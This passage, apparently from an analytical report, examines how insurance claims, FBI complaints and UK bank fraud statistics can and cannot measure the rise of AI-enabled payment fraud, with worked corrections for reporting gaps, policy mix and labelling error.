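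A single insurer's customers may not resemble those of other insurers. The customers in Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) are mid-size to large companies with average revenue of $2.04 billion. In Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), according to Hinton, customers with at least $1 billion in revenue had about ten claims per 100 policies. The NAIC totals for 2025 were 56,323 claims on 5.84 million policies, or about one per 100. Company size and policy type probably explain more of this tenfold difference than how well Chubb's customers protect themselves.

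Brokers such as Marsh and Aon, which arrange insurance for companies, publish counts of the incidents their clients report. Aon recorded 1,228 incidents among its US clients in 2024, according to the NAIC report, but that figure includes incidents under both cyber policies and policies that cover professional mistakes.

NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* pools 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. It lists business email compromise, phishing, wire transfer fraud and theft of money as separate causes of loss. A single transfer made under deception could reasonably go under any of the four, so a rise in one category may only reflect a change in how insurers classify the same fraud.

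Crime insurers should hold many of the missing cases, but they publish much less. Their annual statements to US regulators have one line for fidelity insurance and another for burglary and theft, and neither line separates thefts by employees from losses in which an employee was deceived. The Surety & Fidelity Association of America, a trade body, collects more detailed figures from insurers, but mainly for the industry's own use.

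| Dataset | Unit counted | Policyholders covered | Cause of loss | Delay | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC cyber supplement | Claims, policies, premiums, losses | Buyers of cyber cover from US-based insurers | None | Up to 10 months after year-end | Free summary |
| Single insurers (Coalition, Chubb, Resilience) | Claims and their cost | Each insurer's own customers | Often detailed | About 2 months for Coalition and Resilience | Free reports, private claim files |
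| Brokers (Marsh, Aon) | Incidents that clients report | Each broker's own clients | Varies | Usually months | Free summaries |
| NetDiligence | Claims pooled across insurers | Organisations with claims, without a count of policies | Detailed, with overlapping categories | Long, since it pools five years | Published study |
| Crime and fidelity statistics | Premiums and losses | Buyers of crime policies and bonds | Employee theft and deception together | Months for annual statements | Public totals, restricted detail |

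### How much of the harm insurance covers

Insurance pays for only about 1% of global economic losses from cyber incidents, according to an estimate that Hinton reports. One reason is that few companies buy cyber insurance. Hinton also cites an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that 10% to 20% of small and midsize businesses have it. The share may be lower in Japan, where 8.8% of owners of small and midsize businesses said in a 2025 survey that they had it (Sano, 2026, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*).

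Limits reduce the share further. If 15% of companies have cover and their policies pay 8% of a typical theft, as the Blue Compass policy did, insurers pay for 1.2% of the money stolen. This calculation is only an illustration, since the 1% estimate includes ransomware and other losses, but it shows how a market with millions of policies can cover so little of the harm.

A sample of 1% could be large enough to detect a trend if the insured companies were typical, but they probably aren't. Insurers often ask about a company's controls before selling it a policy, and some require checks on payments. The next section considers how to correct for this and for victims who don't report.

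Insurance data are even more limited for consumers. Some can buy personal cover. Allstate Identity Protection's *What does cyber coverage include?* describes a plan that reimburses up to $50,000 a year for scams and other cybercrime. Most people have no such cover and bear the loss themselves unless their bank has to refund them. US law generally requires banks to refund consumers for electronic transfers they didn't authorise, but not for payments they made because a criminal deceived them.

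In Britain, by contrast, the Payment Systems Regulator has since October 2024 required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most consumers, very small businesses and small charities that are tricked into making payments, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's firms split the cost. British payment firms therefore have financial records of many consumer scams that insurers never see.

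*US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that US cybercrime losses in FBI data rose 26%. If most of the increase fell on consumers without insurance, insurers' losses could have stayed flat, and both sets of figures would be right.

### When the insurer is the victim

Insurers have better evidence about frauds against themselves. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) describes how a claimant can photograph minor damage to a car or a home and use AI to make it look severe, or generate a picture of damage that never happened. Other claimants submit fake receipts. The claimant has to send the fake to the insurer, which can keep the file and examine it later, whereas a phone scam may leave no recording of the voice that deceived the victim.

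These cases belong in a separate dataset. False claims for water damage can't be used to tell whether impostors are stealing more from companies, and one type of fraud could rise while the other falls.

The best figures count the fraud that insurers detect. British insurers found £1.16 billion of fraudulent general insurance claims in 2024, according to Association of British Insurers research reported in the trade magazine Insurance Times. There were 98,400 cases, 12% more than the year before, worth about £11,800 on average. But the total covers every method of fraud, from staged car crashes to small exaggerations, so it doesn't show how much fraud involved AI. It also depends on how hard insurers look for fraud. Matt Gilham, a fraud consultant, told Insurance Times that nobody consistently measures how often claimants submit fraudulent evidence, particularly documents.

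Insurers also have some discretion over what they treat as fraud. Debevoise notes that when proof is inconclusive, they often pay the undisputed part of a claim and refuse the inflated part. One insurer might record such a case as detected fraud and another as an ordinary claim settled for less.

Opinion surveys give much more dramatic numbers. Verisk, a data company that sells fraud detection tools, commissioned surveys of 300 US insurance claims professionals and 1,000 consumers for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). Of the professionals, 98% agreed that AI editing tools are fuelling a rise in fraud with digital media, and 99% had come across manipulated or AI-altered documents. The 99% figure doesn't show how common these documents are, because it includes anyone who has seen even one. Among consumers, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to make a small edit to strengthen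 a claim, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone had done it.

An insurer could get a better estimate by running the same detection software on random samples of its own claim photographs from 2021 and 2026. Hardly any of the 2021 photographs could have come from modern AI image tools, so the share flagged that year would show the software's false alarm rate. A higher share in 2026 would suggest real growth in AI-made images. The insurer would need the original files, but Gilham points out that some insurers' systems strip out the metadata, the hidden information about how and when a picture was made.

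### Which data to use

For payment fraud against businesses, the best public source is a cyber insurer that reports funds transfer fraud separately and gives the number of policies, as Coalition does. A researcher with access to claim files should add the social engineering claims from crime policies, and match names and dates so that a theft that led to two claims is counted once. The files should also give the full amount stolen, before any recovery, retention or sublimit. That amount is more useful than what the insurer paid because changes in policy terms don't affect it. The NAIC supplement can help check whether one insurer's growth in policies or total claims is unusual, but not whether fraud has risen.

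The best data on account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of a victim's account, depends on the type of account. For company email, cyber insurers' business email compromise claims are the obvious choice if the insurer can separate accounts that criminals got into from those they only imitated. For company bank accounts, computer fraud and funds transfer fraud claims under crime policies are better, because these policies have higher limits and so their claims leave out less of the loss. For consumers' accounts, banks' records are better, because banks often have to refund the money.

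For most consumer scams, no insurance dataset is adequate. British payment firms' reimbursement records come closest to a claims file. In countries without a reimbursement rule, researchers have to rely on banks' fraud reports, complaints to the police and surveys of victims.

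## Correcting for unreported losses and changing numbers of policies

Even a well-chosen dataset contains only a fraction of the thefts that took place. Before a theft shows up in an insurer's published figures, the victim has to notice it, hold a policy that covers it, lose more than the retention and notify the insurer. The insurer then has to accept the claim, record it as the right kind of loss and publish the result. If $F_{\text{true}}$ is the number of thefts per company per year, the recorded frequency is

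$$F_{\text{recorded}} = F_{\text{true}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_7$$

where each $p$ is the share of thefts reaching a filter that get through it. Nobody knows most of these shares, but a trend depends only on how they change. Dividing one year's equation by the previous year's gives

$$\frac{F_{\text{recorded, new}}}{F_{\text{recorded, old}}} = \frac{F_{\text{true, new}}}{F_{\text{true, old}}} \times \frac{p_{1,\text{new}}}{p_{1,\text{old}}} \times \dots \times \frac{p_{7,\text{new}}}{p_{7,\text{old}}}$$

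A filter cancels out when we compare two years if it lets through the same share of losses in both, even if that share is tiny. But a change in the share can be mistaken for a change in crime. For example, if the share of victims who notify their insurer rises from 40% to 50%, claims rise by 25% even though criminals steal no more than before. This increase is as large as the rise due to AI in the earlier example with $R = 1.25$.

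| Filter | A change that adds claims without adding crime | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Companies check their payments more often | Reduce recent claims, if better deceptions take longer to discover |
| Insured | More companies buy cover | Add claims, if news of deepfakes sells policies |
| Above the retention | Insurers lower retentions | Hide a rise, if automated attacks take small sums |
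| Notified | Insurers offer help with recovering money | Add claims, if publicity makes victims less embarrassed |
| Accepted | Policies cover more kinds of deception | Reduce paid claims, if insurers exclude deepfakes |
| Recorded | An insurer starts counting notifications as claims | Move claims between categories, if insurers create one for AI |
| Published | More insurers release figures | Add reports of AI cases, because they attract attention |

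### Small thefts and recovered money

Retentions can keep most of a rise in fraud out of insurance data, as British bank records show. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the British banks' trade body compiles from its members' data, covers frauds in which a criminal tricks an account holder into making a payment. Cases on business accounts rose 13% in 2025, from 6,617 to 7,504. Purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, account for the whole increase. They cost businesses about £2,700 on average, so a company with a £20,000 retention could rarely claim for one, and its insurer would have seen almost none of the rise.

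Thefts may be getting smaller elsewhere too. Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments that British customers start through third-party apps, reported that the average fraud loss fell to £676 in early 2026 while cases became more frequent.

Retentions can also change. NAIC notes that many US companies used the lower prices of 2024 to buy policies with higher limits and smaller retentions. If a company cuts its retention from $25,000 to $10,000, every theft between those two amounts becomes a possible claim. An analyst with claim files can correct for this by counting only thefts above a fixed amount, such as $50,000, that exceeds the retentions in both years. However, this excludes small thefts, where automation may have its largest effect.

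Recovered money also distorts the trend. UK Finance counts the full sum stolen, including any money that victims later get back. Measured this way, combined consumer and business losses from these payment frauds rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. But victims got back £354.3 million, up from £271.7 million the year before, so their remaining losses rose only 5%. On business accounts, the full sum fell 11% and the remaining loss fell 25%. An insurer normally pays for the remaining loss, so its records could show business losses falling more than twice as fast as the amount stolen.

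The FBI can ask banks to freeze stolen money before criminals move it on. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 3,900 such attempts in 2025, which froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In one case, a city government office in Oregon had wired more than $6 million to a criminal. The FBI had flagged the receiving account a month earlier after another complaint, and the city's bank recalled the transfer. Because the money was recovered, an insurer might have recorded a notification but no loss, even though the deception had worked.

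The number of notifications is also a poor guide to losses, because most notifications cost insurers little. The broker Willis found that incidents at suppliers made up 42% of ransomware notifications but only 5% of ransomware costs, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). A rise in notifications could come entirely from cheap incidents like these.

### Claims that arrive late

The most recent year in any insurance dataset is incomplete. Some victims haven't reported their losses yet, and adjusters are still revising the cost of open claims. In 2024 US insurers closed about 82 cyber claims for every 100 that policyholders reported. Actuaries call later changes to a year's total loss development, and account for it by comparing years after the same amount of time has passed.

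Suppose the 2024 policies had produced 80 fraud claims by the end of 2024 and 100 by the end of 2025, and the 2025 policies had produced 88 by the end of 2025. Compared at the same age, claims rose 10%, from 80 to 88. Comparing 88 with 100 would instead suggest a 12% fall, because the 2024 policies have had an extra year to produce claims. If late claims arrive at the same pace as before, the 2025 total will grow by a quarter, to 110.

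That last step fails if the delay changes. An insurer that makes reporting easier will receive claims sooner, and the old growth rate will then overstate the final total. If deceptions take longer to discover, the old rate will understate it. UK Finance warns that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so many cases that banks confirmed in 2025 probably began earlier.

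Businesses usually discover payment fraud faster, often when the real supplier asks for its money. The slowest cyber claims are those that other people bring against a policyholder, for example after a data breach. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that these claims are increasing by 30% and that AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, expects them to make future losses less certain. So total cyber losses for 2025 will probably change more than losses from payment fraud.

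### Claims per policy when the policies change

US-based insurers reported 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. That looks like a surge until one divides by the number of policies, which rose 33%, to 5.84 million:

$$\frac{1.20}{1.33} \approx 0.90$$

Claims per policy fell by about 10%, from 1.07 to 0.96 per 100 policies.

The fall is misleading as well, because most of the new policies were endorsements, and adding a million of them increases the number of policies much more than the number of claims. Endorsements made up 62.8% of policies in 2025 but only 3.9% of premium. AM Best puts the average premium at $151 for an endorsement and $2,287 for a primary cyber policy, which pays first when there is a loss, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth*. The broker IOA warns clients that endorsements fall short of a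 separate cyber policy, partly because of their restrictive wording.

To remove this effect, an analyst can hold the mix of policies fixed. With claims by policy type for both years, one would simply compare each type with itself. If only the total is available for the later year, one can ask how many claims the new policies would have produced at the old rates:

$$\text{change at fixed mix} = \frac{\text{claims in 2025}}{\sum_i X_{i,2025} \times f_{i,2024}}$$

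Here $X_{i,2025}$ is the number of policies of type $i$ in 2025 and $f_{i,2024}$ is that type's claims per policy in 2024. The claims per policy come from NAIC's 2024 figures, and Hinton reports how much each type grew. The third type, excess policies, pays only after a loss has used up the primary policy's limit. The 2024 claim numbers in the table are NAIC's closed claims for each type divided by its closure rate.

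| Policy type | Policies, 2024 | Claims, 2024 | Claims per 100 policies | Change in policies, 2025 | Expected claims, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1.82 million | 30,100 | 1.66 | +13.6% | 34,200 |
| Excess | 0.14 million | 14,700 | 10.2 | −45.3% | 8,100 |
| Endorsement | 2.41 million | 2,100 | 0.09 | +53.8% | 3,200 |
| All | 4.37 million | 46,900 | 1.07 | +33% | 45,500 |

At 2024 claim rates, insurers would have received about 45,500 claims in 2025. They received 56,323, so claim frequency rose by about 24% with the mix of policies held fixed.

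This estimate depends heavily on the excess policies, and the data on them look odd. The number of excess policies fell by 45%, but their share of premium rose from 31% to 32.5%. For both to be true, the average premium for an excess policy would have had to double while cyber prices were falling. Perhaps insurers counted these policies differently in 2025, which was only the second year that NAIC's form listed them separately. If the fall isn't real and the expected claims on excess policies stayed at 14,700, total expected claims would be 52,100 and frequency would have risen by only 8%.

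Excess policies also inflate the claim count. Insurers paid on fewer than 5% of the excess claims they closed in 2024, compared with 35% of primary claims. Many of the excess claims were probably precautionary reports of incidents that the insured companies had also reported to their primary insurers, so NAIC's total may count some incidents twice.

The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size, and even the direction is reliable only if new customers within each type resemble the old ones. The claims also include ransomware, data breaches and lawsuits, so a rise of 8% or 24% doesn't show that payment fraud increased.

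The same correction isn't possible for the years before generative AI. Until the 2024 filings, insurers reported only two groups, stand-alone policies and cover sold as part of a package (NAIC, *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market*, 2024). The new form also dropped identity theft. To build a long series, a researcher would need an insurer's own files, sorted by the same rules for every year.

Premium isn't a good substitute for the number of policies. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the US market has nearly tripled in size since 2020. The number of policies grew by only about 45% over the same period, and much of the difference comes from the price increases of 2021 and 2022. Dividing claims by premium would have made cyberattacks seem rarer just because insurance cost more.

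Company size needs the same treatment as policy type. Claims Journal (2026) reported that average severity in Chubb's 2025 claims rose from about $619,000 to $759,000 for mid-size companies and fell from about $215,000 to $142,000 for small ones. If Chubb had sold more policies to small companies that year, its overall average could have fallen even though mid-size companies were losing more per claim.

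### Which companies get insurance

Insurers don't sell to everyone who applies, and many ask for security controls first. The frequency of fraud claims can therefore fall because an insurer has changed which customers it covers. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers. Of these, 2,000 have weak payment checks and suffer fraud at a rate of 3% a year, while the other 8,000 have good checks and a rate of 0.5%. The insurer receives 100 claims a year, a frequency of 1%. It then refuses to renew half of the weak group. The remaining 9,000 customers make 70 claims a year, a frequency of 0.78%. Frequency has fallen by 22%, even though no company has improved its checks and criminals are as active as before.

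Insurers can also become less selective about whom they cover. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research group, says that insurers influence their customers' security, but that market conditions may weaken this influence. When prices fall, an insurer that insists on strict controls may lose the customer to a rival. NAIC cites an estimate by the broker Howden that global cyber insurance prices peaked in mid-2022 and had since fallen by 22%. ChatGPT was released a few months after the peak. So if insurers gradually accepted applicants with weaker security or offered wider cover in these years, claims would have risen at about the time we would expect to see an effect of AI.

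In *2026 Cyber + Technology State of the Market at a Glance*, the broker CRC Group (2026) credits tighter security requirements and better risk selection with keeping cyber insurance profitable. Both would lower recorded fraud. CRC Group also says that buyers can now get higher limits and broader terms than in 2020 to 2022, which would raise recorded fraud.

Following only companies that the same insurer covered in both years, on similar terms, partly corrects for these changes. It removes newcomers, but not the bias from companies that left after a bad loss. Comparing only companies with identical controls in both years would correct too much, because it would exclude the effect of defences that companies adopt in response to AI, which is part of real-world uplift.

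### Why insurers publish

Insurers and brokers choose most of what they publish about claims, and they usually have something to sell. CRC Group reports that US cyber claims rose nearly 40%, and tells readers it is "a great time to be a buyer". Both statements can be true, but a company that sells insurance benefits when readers are worried and think cover is cheap. An insurer that also sells security services has a reason to show that its customers suffer fewer attacks than others.

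UK Finance, which represents banks, also has an interest in its figures, because it uses them to argue that technology and telecoms companies should help pay for fraud. Two companies that sell fraud detection wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report, and one of them says there that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose 62% in 2025. Confirmed cases across UK Finance's members rose only 7%. Banks may have stopped most of the extra attempts, or the company's software may have got better at detecting attempts.

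Accurate numbers can still mislead if companies report them selectively. A company can lead with claim frequency one year and severity the next, depending on which is more striking. A series published every year with the same definition is safer to rely on than a headline percentage, and filings that regulators require are safer still.

### Police and bank figures as a check

Police and bank records have their own gaps, but they don't depend on retentions or on who buys insurance. If claims, police complaints and bank losses all rose together, a change in one insurer's policies would be very unlikely to explain the rise.

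The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025. Of these, 24,768 concerned business email compromise, up from 21,442 in 2024. Losses from business email compromise rose from $2.77 billion in 2024 to $3.05 billion in 2025, but they were $2.95 billion in 2023, so the increase over two years was 3%.

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise (FBI) | +16% | +10% |
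| All payment fraud on business accounts (UK Finance) | +13% | −11% |
| Invoice fraud on business accounts (UK Finance) | −7% | −13% |
| Impersonation of chief executives (UK Finance) | −29% | −53% |

The FBI's 16% increase isn't directly comparable to the 15% rise in the frequency of Coalition's business email compromise claims in 2025, because the categories differ. The FBI's average loss was $123,000 and Coalition's was $27,000, probably because Coalition counts many of the expensive cases as funds transfer fraud. Each category's share of Coalition's claims implies that the two together became about 3% less frequent. So either Coalition's customers did better than other American companies, or a larger share of victims reported to the FBI.

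The British figures are harder to reconcile with a wave of AI fraud against businesses. Deepfakes should help criminals most with impersonating chief executives, yet British banks recorded only 197 cases of this in 2025, with losses of £5.6 million. This type of fraud declined while consumer scams rose, with losses from investment scams up 40%. UK Finance thinks banks can stop false invoices and impostors more easily because they can check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, whereas the victim of an investment scam intends to pay the criminal. The decline doesn't prove that AI had no effect, since these checks may have outweighed it.

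Changes in reporting affect these sources too. CyberScoop points out that the FBI's figures include only the complaints victims submit, and that an unknown number of victims never submit one. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell 36% between 2023 and 2025. Criminals may have sent less phishing, but people may also have become less likely to report it. In Britain, 2025 was the first full year in which banks had to refund most defrauded consumers and very small businesses. This gave more victims a reason to report fraud, which may explain some of the 7% rise in cases.

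Estimates of total losses don't always solve this problem. The Consumer Federation of America put Americans' losses to online crime at $148.2 billion in 2025, more than seven times what victims reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate builds on the FBI's data, and the ratio is the same for cryptocurrency losses as for the total, which suggests that it multiplies the FBI's figures by a fixed number. The estimate therefore rose by 26%, the same as the FBI's total. If the share of losses that victims report had risen from 14% to 18%, the FBI's total would have risen that much even if actual losses hadn't changed, and a fixed multiplier would have shown $30 billion in additional losses.

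Surveys can measure the reporting rate by asking a random sample whether they had been defrauded and whom they told. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covers how common payment fraud is and how victims reported it. Repeating the same questions every year would show whether reporting had changed. Surveys of companies need a very large sample for this. If one company in 200 suffers a payment fraud each year, a survey of 2,000 companies would find about ten victims. If four of them notified an insurer, the true share of victims who notify an insurer could be from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide a range to detect a change from 40% to 50%.

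### Matching two incomplete lists

Another way to estimate the unreported thefts is to compare two lists of victims. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If an insurer's list has $n_1$ thefts, the police list has $n_2$ thefts from the same insurer's customers, and $m$ thefts are on both, the estimated total is

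$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the insurer knows of 200 thefts, the police know of 300, and 60 are on both lists. The police list then contains 30% of the insurer's cases. If it also contains 30% of all cases, there were 1,000 thefts. Published totals aren't enough to make this estimate, because the analyst has to match names, dates and amounts across the two lists. A missed match makes the number of shared cases too small and the estimate too large.

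The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a theft more likely to be on the other. Insurers break this assumption when they tell policyholders to go to the police, and they have good reason to. According to a brochure from the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, a complaint can lead banks to freeze the stolen money, which would also reduce the insurer's loss.

Suppose there were 1,000 thefts and the insurer persuades 80% of its 200 claimants to file a police complaint. The other 800 victims still file complaints at the old rate of 30%. The police then have 400 complaints, 160 of them from claimants, so the estimate is $200 \times 400 / 160 = 500$, half the true number. If insurers began giving this advice between one year and the next, the method would show fraud halving even though the number of thefts had not changed. Large thefts cause a similar error, because victims are more likely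 to report them to both the insurer and the police.

Comparing the dates of police complaints and insurance claims can help. Suppose 60 of the 200 claimants would have gone to the police without the insurer's advice, 40 of them before they contacted the insurer. Counting only those early complaints leaves 40 matches and a police list of 280, for an estimate of 1,400. This is too high because it leaves out the 20 claimants who would have gone to the police later anyway. If the insurer's advice is the only link between the lists, the true number lies between 500, the estimate from all matches, and 1,400. Making a separate estimate for each range of theft size would reduce the error from large losses, and bank records could serve as a third list to test whether the first two are independent.

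## Deciding whether AI was involved in a loss

Even a complete count of thefts would not show how many involved AI. Someone would have to check each case for signs of AI and record the result. Most insurers aren't yet set up to track claims that AI helped to cause, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026), which summarises a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial.

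### What a claims handler sees

When a company reports a theft, the claims handler asks whether an employee or a criminal ordered the transfer, whether anyone phoned the supplier to confirm the new bank details, and how much the bank recovered. The answers determine what the insurer pays and how it classifies the claim, for example as funds transfer fraud or business email compromise. Whether the criminal wrote the email with a chatbot usually affects neither, so the handler has little reason to ask. Classified this way, the theft after the deepfake Teams call would look much like one that began with a plain email.

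Some uses of AI come to light anyway. Suppose an employee hears her chief executive on the phone, makes a payment, and learns the next day that he never called. She knows his voice, so a voice clone is the obvious explanation, though a good mimic on a bad line could also have fooled her. If the instruction had come by email, she couldn't tell whether AI wrote it, even after learning that the chief executive didn't, because a person could have written the same words.

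AI-written emails can contain traces of AI use, but victims are unlikely to find them. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails in a single invoice fraud campaign. Criminals posing as chief executives told finance staff to pay invoices of nearly $50,000, and included a forged conversation between the chief executive and the software company ServiceNow to make the request convincing. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft suspected AI because of long comments in the emails' underlying code, labelled sections and very uniform templates.

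An employee who opens such an email doesn't see the code. Only someone with many copies to compare can see the uniformity, and a claims handler may have just one. Human programmers also write comments and reuse templates, so these signs aren't proof. Even with a million emails, Microsoft could not determine how much of the content AI had generated. Other uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot which companies to target, leave no trace in the message.

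This difference skews labelled cases towards deepfakes. Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 thefts, 900 with AI-written text and 100 with a cloned voice. If handlers recognise AI in 5% of the text cases and 80% of the voice cases, they label 45 text cases and 80 voice cases. Deepfakes then make up 64% of the labelled cases but only 10% of the thefts that involved AI. If criminals switch from text to cloned voices in another 100 thefts, the number of labelled cases rises from 125 to 200, even though the number of thefts involving AI has not changed.

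Public databases may have a similar skew. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that RAND researchers examined a database with 713 incidents involving generative AI, 599 of which (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. People may misuse AI in these ways more often, but an incident gets into such a database only if somebody notices the AI, which is much more likely with a fake video of a celebrity than with a well-written invoice.

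### Allianz's four types of AI loss

Allianz Commercial's November 2026 report on AI losses divides them into four types. AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers based on current claims data, according to the company's press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026). Yet AI came second in Allianz's 2026 ranking of the risks that worry businesses, up from tenth the year before.

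| Type | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An AI system causes the harm through a wrong output or decision | A truck's driver-assist system allegedly misses a vehicle in its blind spot |
| AI-related | AI is a major factor in a wider business or legal problem | Shareholders sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do |
| AI-accelerated | AI enables, scales up or speeds up malicious activity | Criminals use a deepfake to obtain a payment |
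| AI-dependency | Something else causes the event, but reliance on AI makes the loss worse | A retailer's warehouses fall back on paper when a platform fails |

Only the AI-accelerated type is relevant to fraud against policyholders, and the largest cases Allianz describes belong to other types. The company says a case like the truck crash or a shareholder lawsuit could cost insurers about $100 million. Investors filed 22 AI-related class actions in the United States in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Lawsuits alone could therefore put AI in the top 20, even if fraud did not increase.

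The AI-accelerated type also includes both thefts that AI made possible and thefts that it only made faster, so a count of these losses would measure the use of AI, not the harm it added.

Allianz thinks the low ranking understates the problem. Insurers may record AI losses under cyber, crime or liability policies, and Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of losses in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. Michael Daum, who leads the company's work on AI claims, says the confirmed losses are almost certainly only a small part of the total.

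He may be right, particularly about phishing, where AI leaves little evidence. But missing evidence can't show that the number of hidden cases is large, because claim files would look much the same if criminals rarely used AI. Allianz also sells insurance against the risks it describes. Another insurer, Resilience, reports that it has seen no losses attributable to AI, but that doesn't show such losses are rare, because its claims handlers may have been unable to recognise them.

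Allianz is building a framework to track AI claims by cause of loss across all its types of insurance. Some claims will fit more than one category. Hinton gives the example of a claim over a facial recognition tool that violates people's privacy, which could count as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both. An insurer can avoid having to choose by recording whether AI was involved separately from the type of loss, as the FBI does.

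### How the FBI labels a complaint

The FBI gives a complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud. Analysts who review the complaint can then add labels for the tools involved "as appropriate". The label "AI Related" means that the complaint mentions AI, and its definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used it. A complaint about a fake fund that promised to trade with AI would qualify even if the scammers used no AI themselves.

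The FBI's figure of $893 million for AI-related losses in 2025 comes from these labels. The share of losses labeled as AI-related varies widely between crime types.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
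| Tech support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. People aged 60 or over lost $352 million of the total. Business email compromise, the type closest to what business insurers cover, accounts for only 3%, so the total is a poor guide to insured losses. The shares for single crime types may be somewhat low, because the FBI's full breakdown adds up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

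The 135 AI-related cases of business email compromise cost an average of $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such cases. AI may lead to larger thefts, but companies that lose more also have more reason to hire investigators, who may find AI that others would miss. A few large cases could also account for the difference. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million (roughly $25 million) after a deepfake video call, as Hinton notes. One more theft of that size would have nearly doubled the 2025 average for AI-related cases.

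We can't tell from the complaints alone how many AI cases the label misses. If criminals used AI in 82.6% of business email compromise cases, the FBI labelled fewer than one in 150 of the cases with AI. If they used it in 5%, the FBI labelled about one in nine. The 82.6% is the share of phishing emails with signs of AI in the industry figure cited earlier.

The FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, pointing out that investment losses as a whole exceeded $8 billion. It may well be right, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion isn't evidence for this, because the gap would be just as wide if criminals had used AI in only a small share of these scams.

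The FBI's data can't show a trend yet. In its tables on older victims, the FBI notes that it did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. If the 2026 figure is higher, part of the rise may come from victims who have heard more about AI and are more likely to mention it.

### How labelling errors distort the share

Two numbers describe the accuracy of such a label. Sensitivity is the share of losses with AI that receive the label, and specificity is the share of losses without AI that correctly don't. Together with the true share of losses that involve AI, they determine the share that an insurer observes:

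$$\text{observed share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 fraud claims a year, and criminals use AI in half of them. With a sensitivity of 30%, handlers correctly identify 150 of the 500 claims that involved AI. With a specificity of 99%, they also wrongly label 5 of the other 500 as involving AI, so the observed share is 15.5%. The next year the insurer trains its handlers, and sensitivity rises to 60%. They now label 300 claims correctly and 5 wrongly, so the observed share almost doubles to 30.5%, even though criminals still use AI in half of the claims.

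Greater public attention could have the same effect as training. LiveNews.co.nz cites counts from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. The rise could reflect more harm, more people looking for it, or both.

The observed share of losses involving AI can also fall while the true share rises. If better AI leaves fewer traces, sensitivity (the share of AI-involved losses correctly identified) might fall from 60% to 30% while the true share rises from 50% to 80%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the observed share would then drop from 30.5% to 24.2%.

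False alarms matter most when AI is rare. If AI is involved in 1% of losses, an insurer whose detection method has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99% will label 1.3% of losses as involving AI, and about three quarters of those labels will be wrong. A false alarm rate of just over 0.5% would be enough to produce all 135 AI labels in the FBI's business email cases.

The share of losses that victims attribute to AI could even fall as the true share rises. This happens whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 100%. Both were below 50% in the small experiment with scam calls described earlier, where listeners misjudged most of the AI voices and most of the human ones. Real victims should do better than these listeners, because they usually find out later whether the person they thought they had spoken to really called.

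An insurer that knows both error rates can work backwards to the true share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With an observed share of 15.5%, a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%, the correction correctly gives a true share of 50%. But if sensitivity could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the true share could be anywhere from 76% down to 25%. No insurer seems to have published its error rates, so nobody can apply this correction to the existing figures with any confidence.

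### From AI use to AI's effect

Even a perfect label would only count the losses in which criminals used AI. To get the AI-attributable share, one also needs RR, the relative success of attempts with AI, which is the same quantity as $k$ in the earlier formula. If RR is 1.25, then of every 125 thefts with AI, 100 would have happened anyway and 25 would not. The fraction due to AI is $(RR-1)/RR$, or 20%. Applied to all losses, this gives

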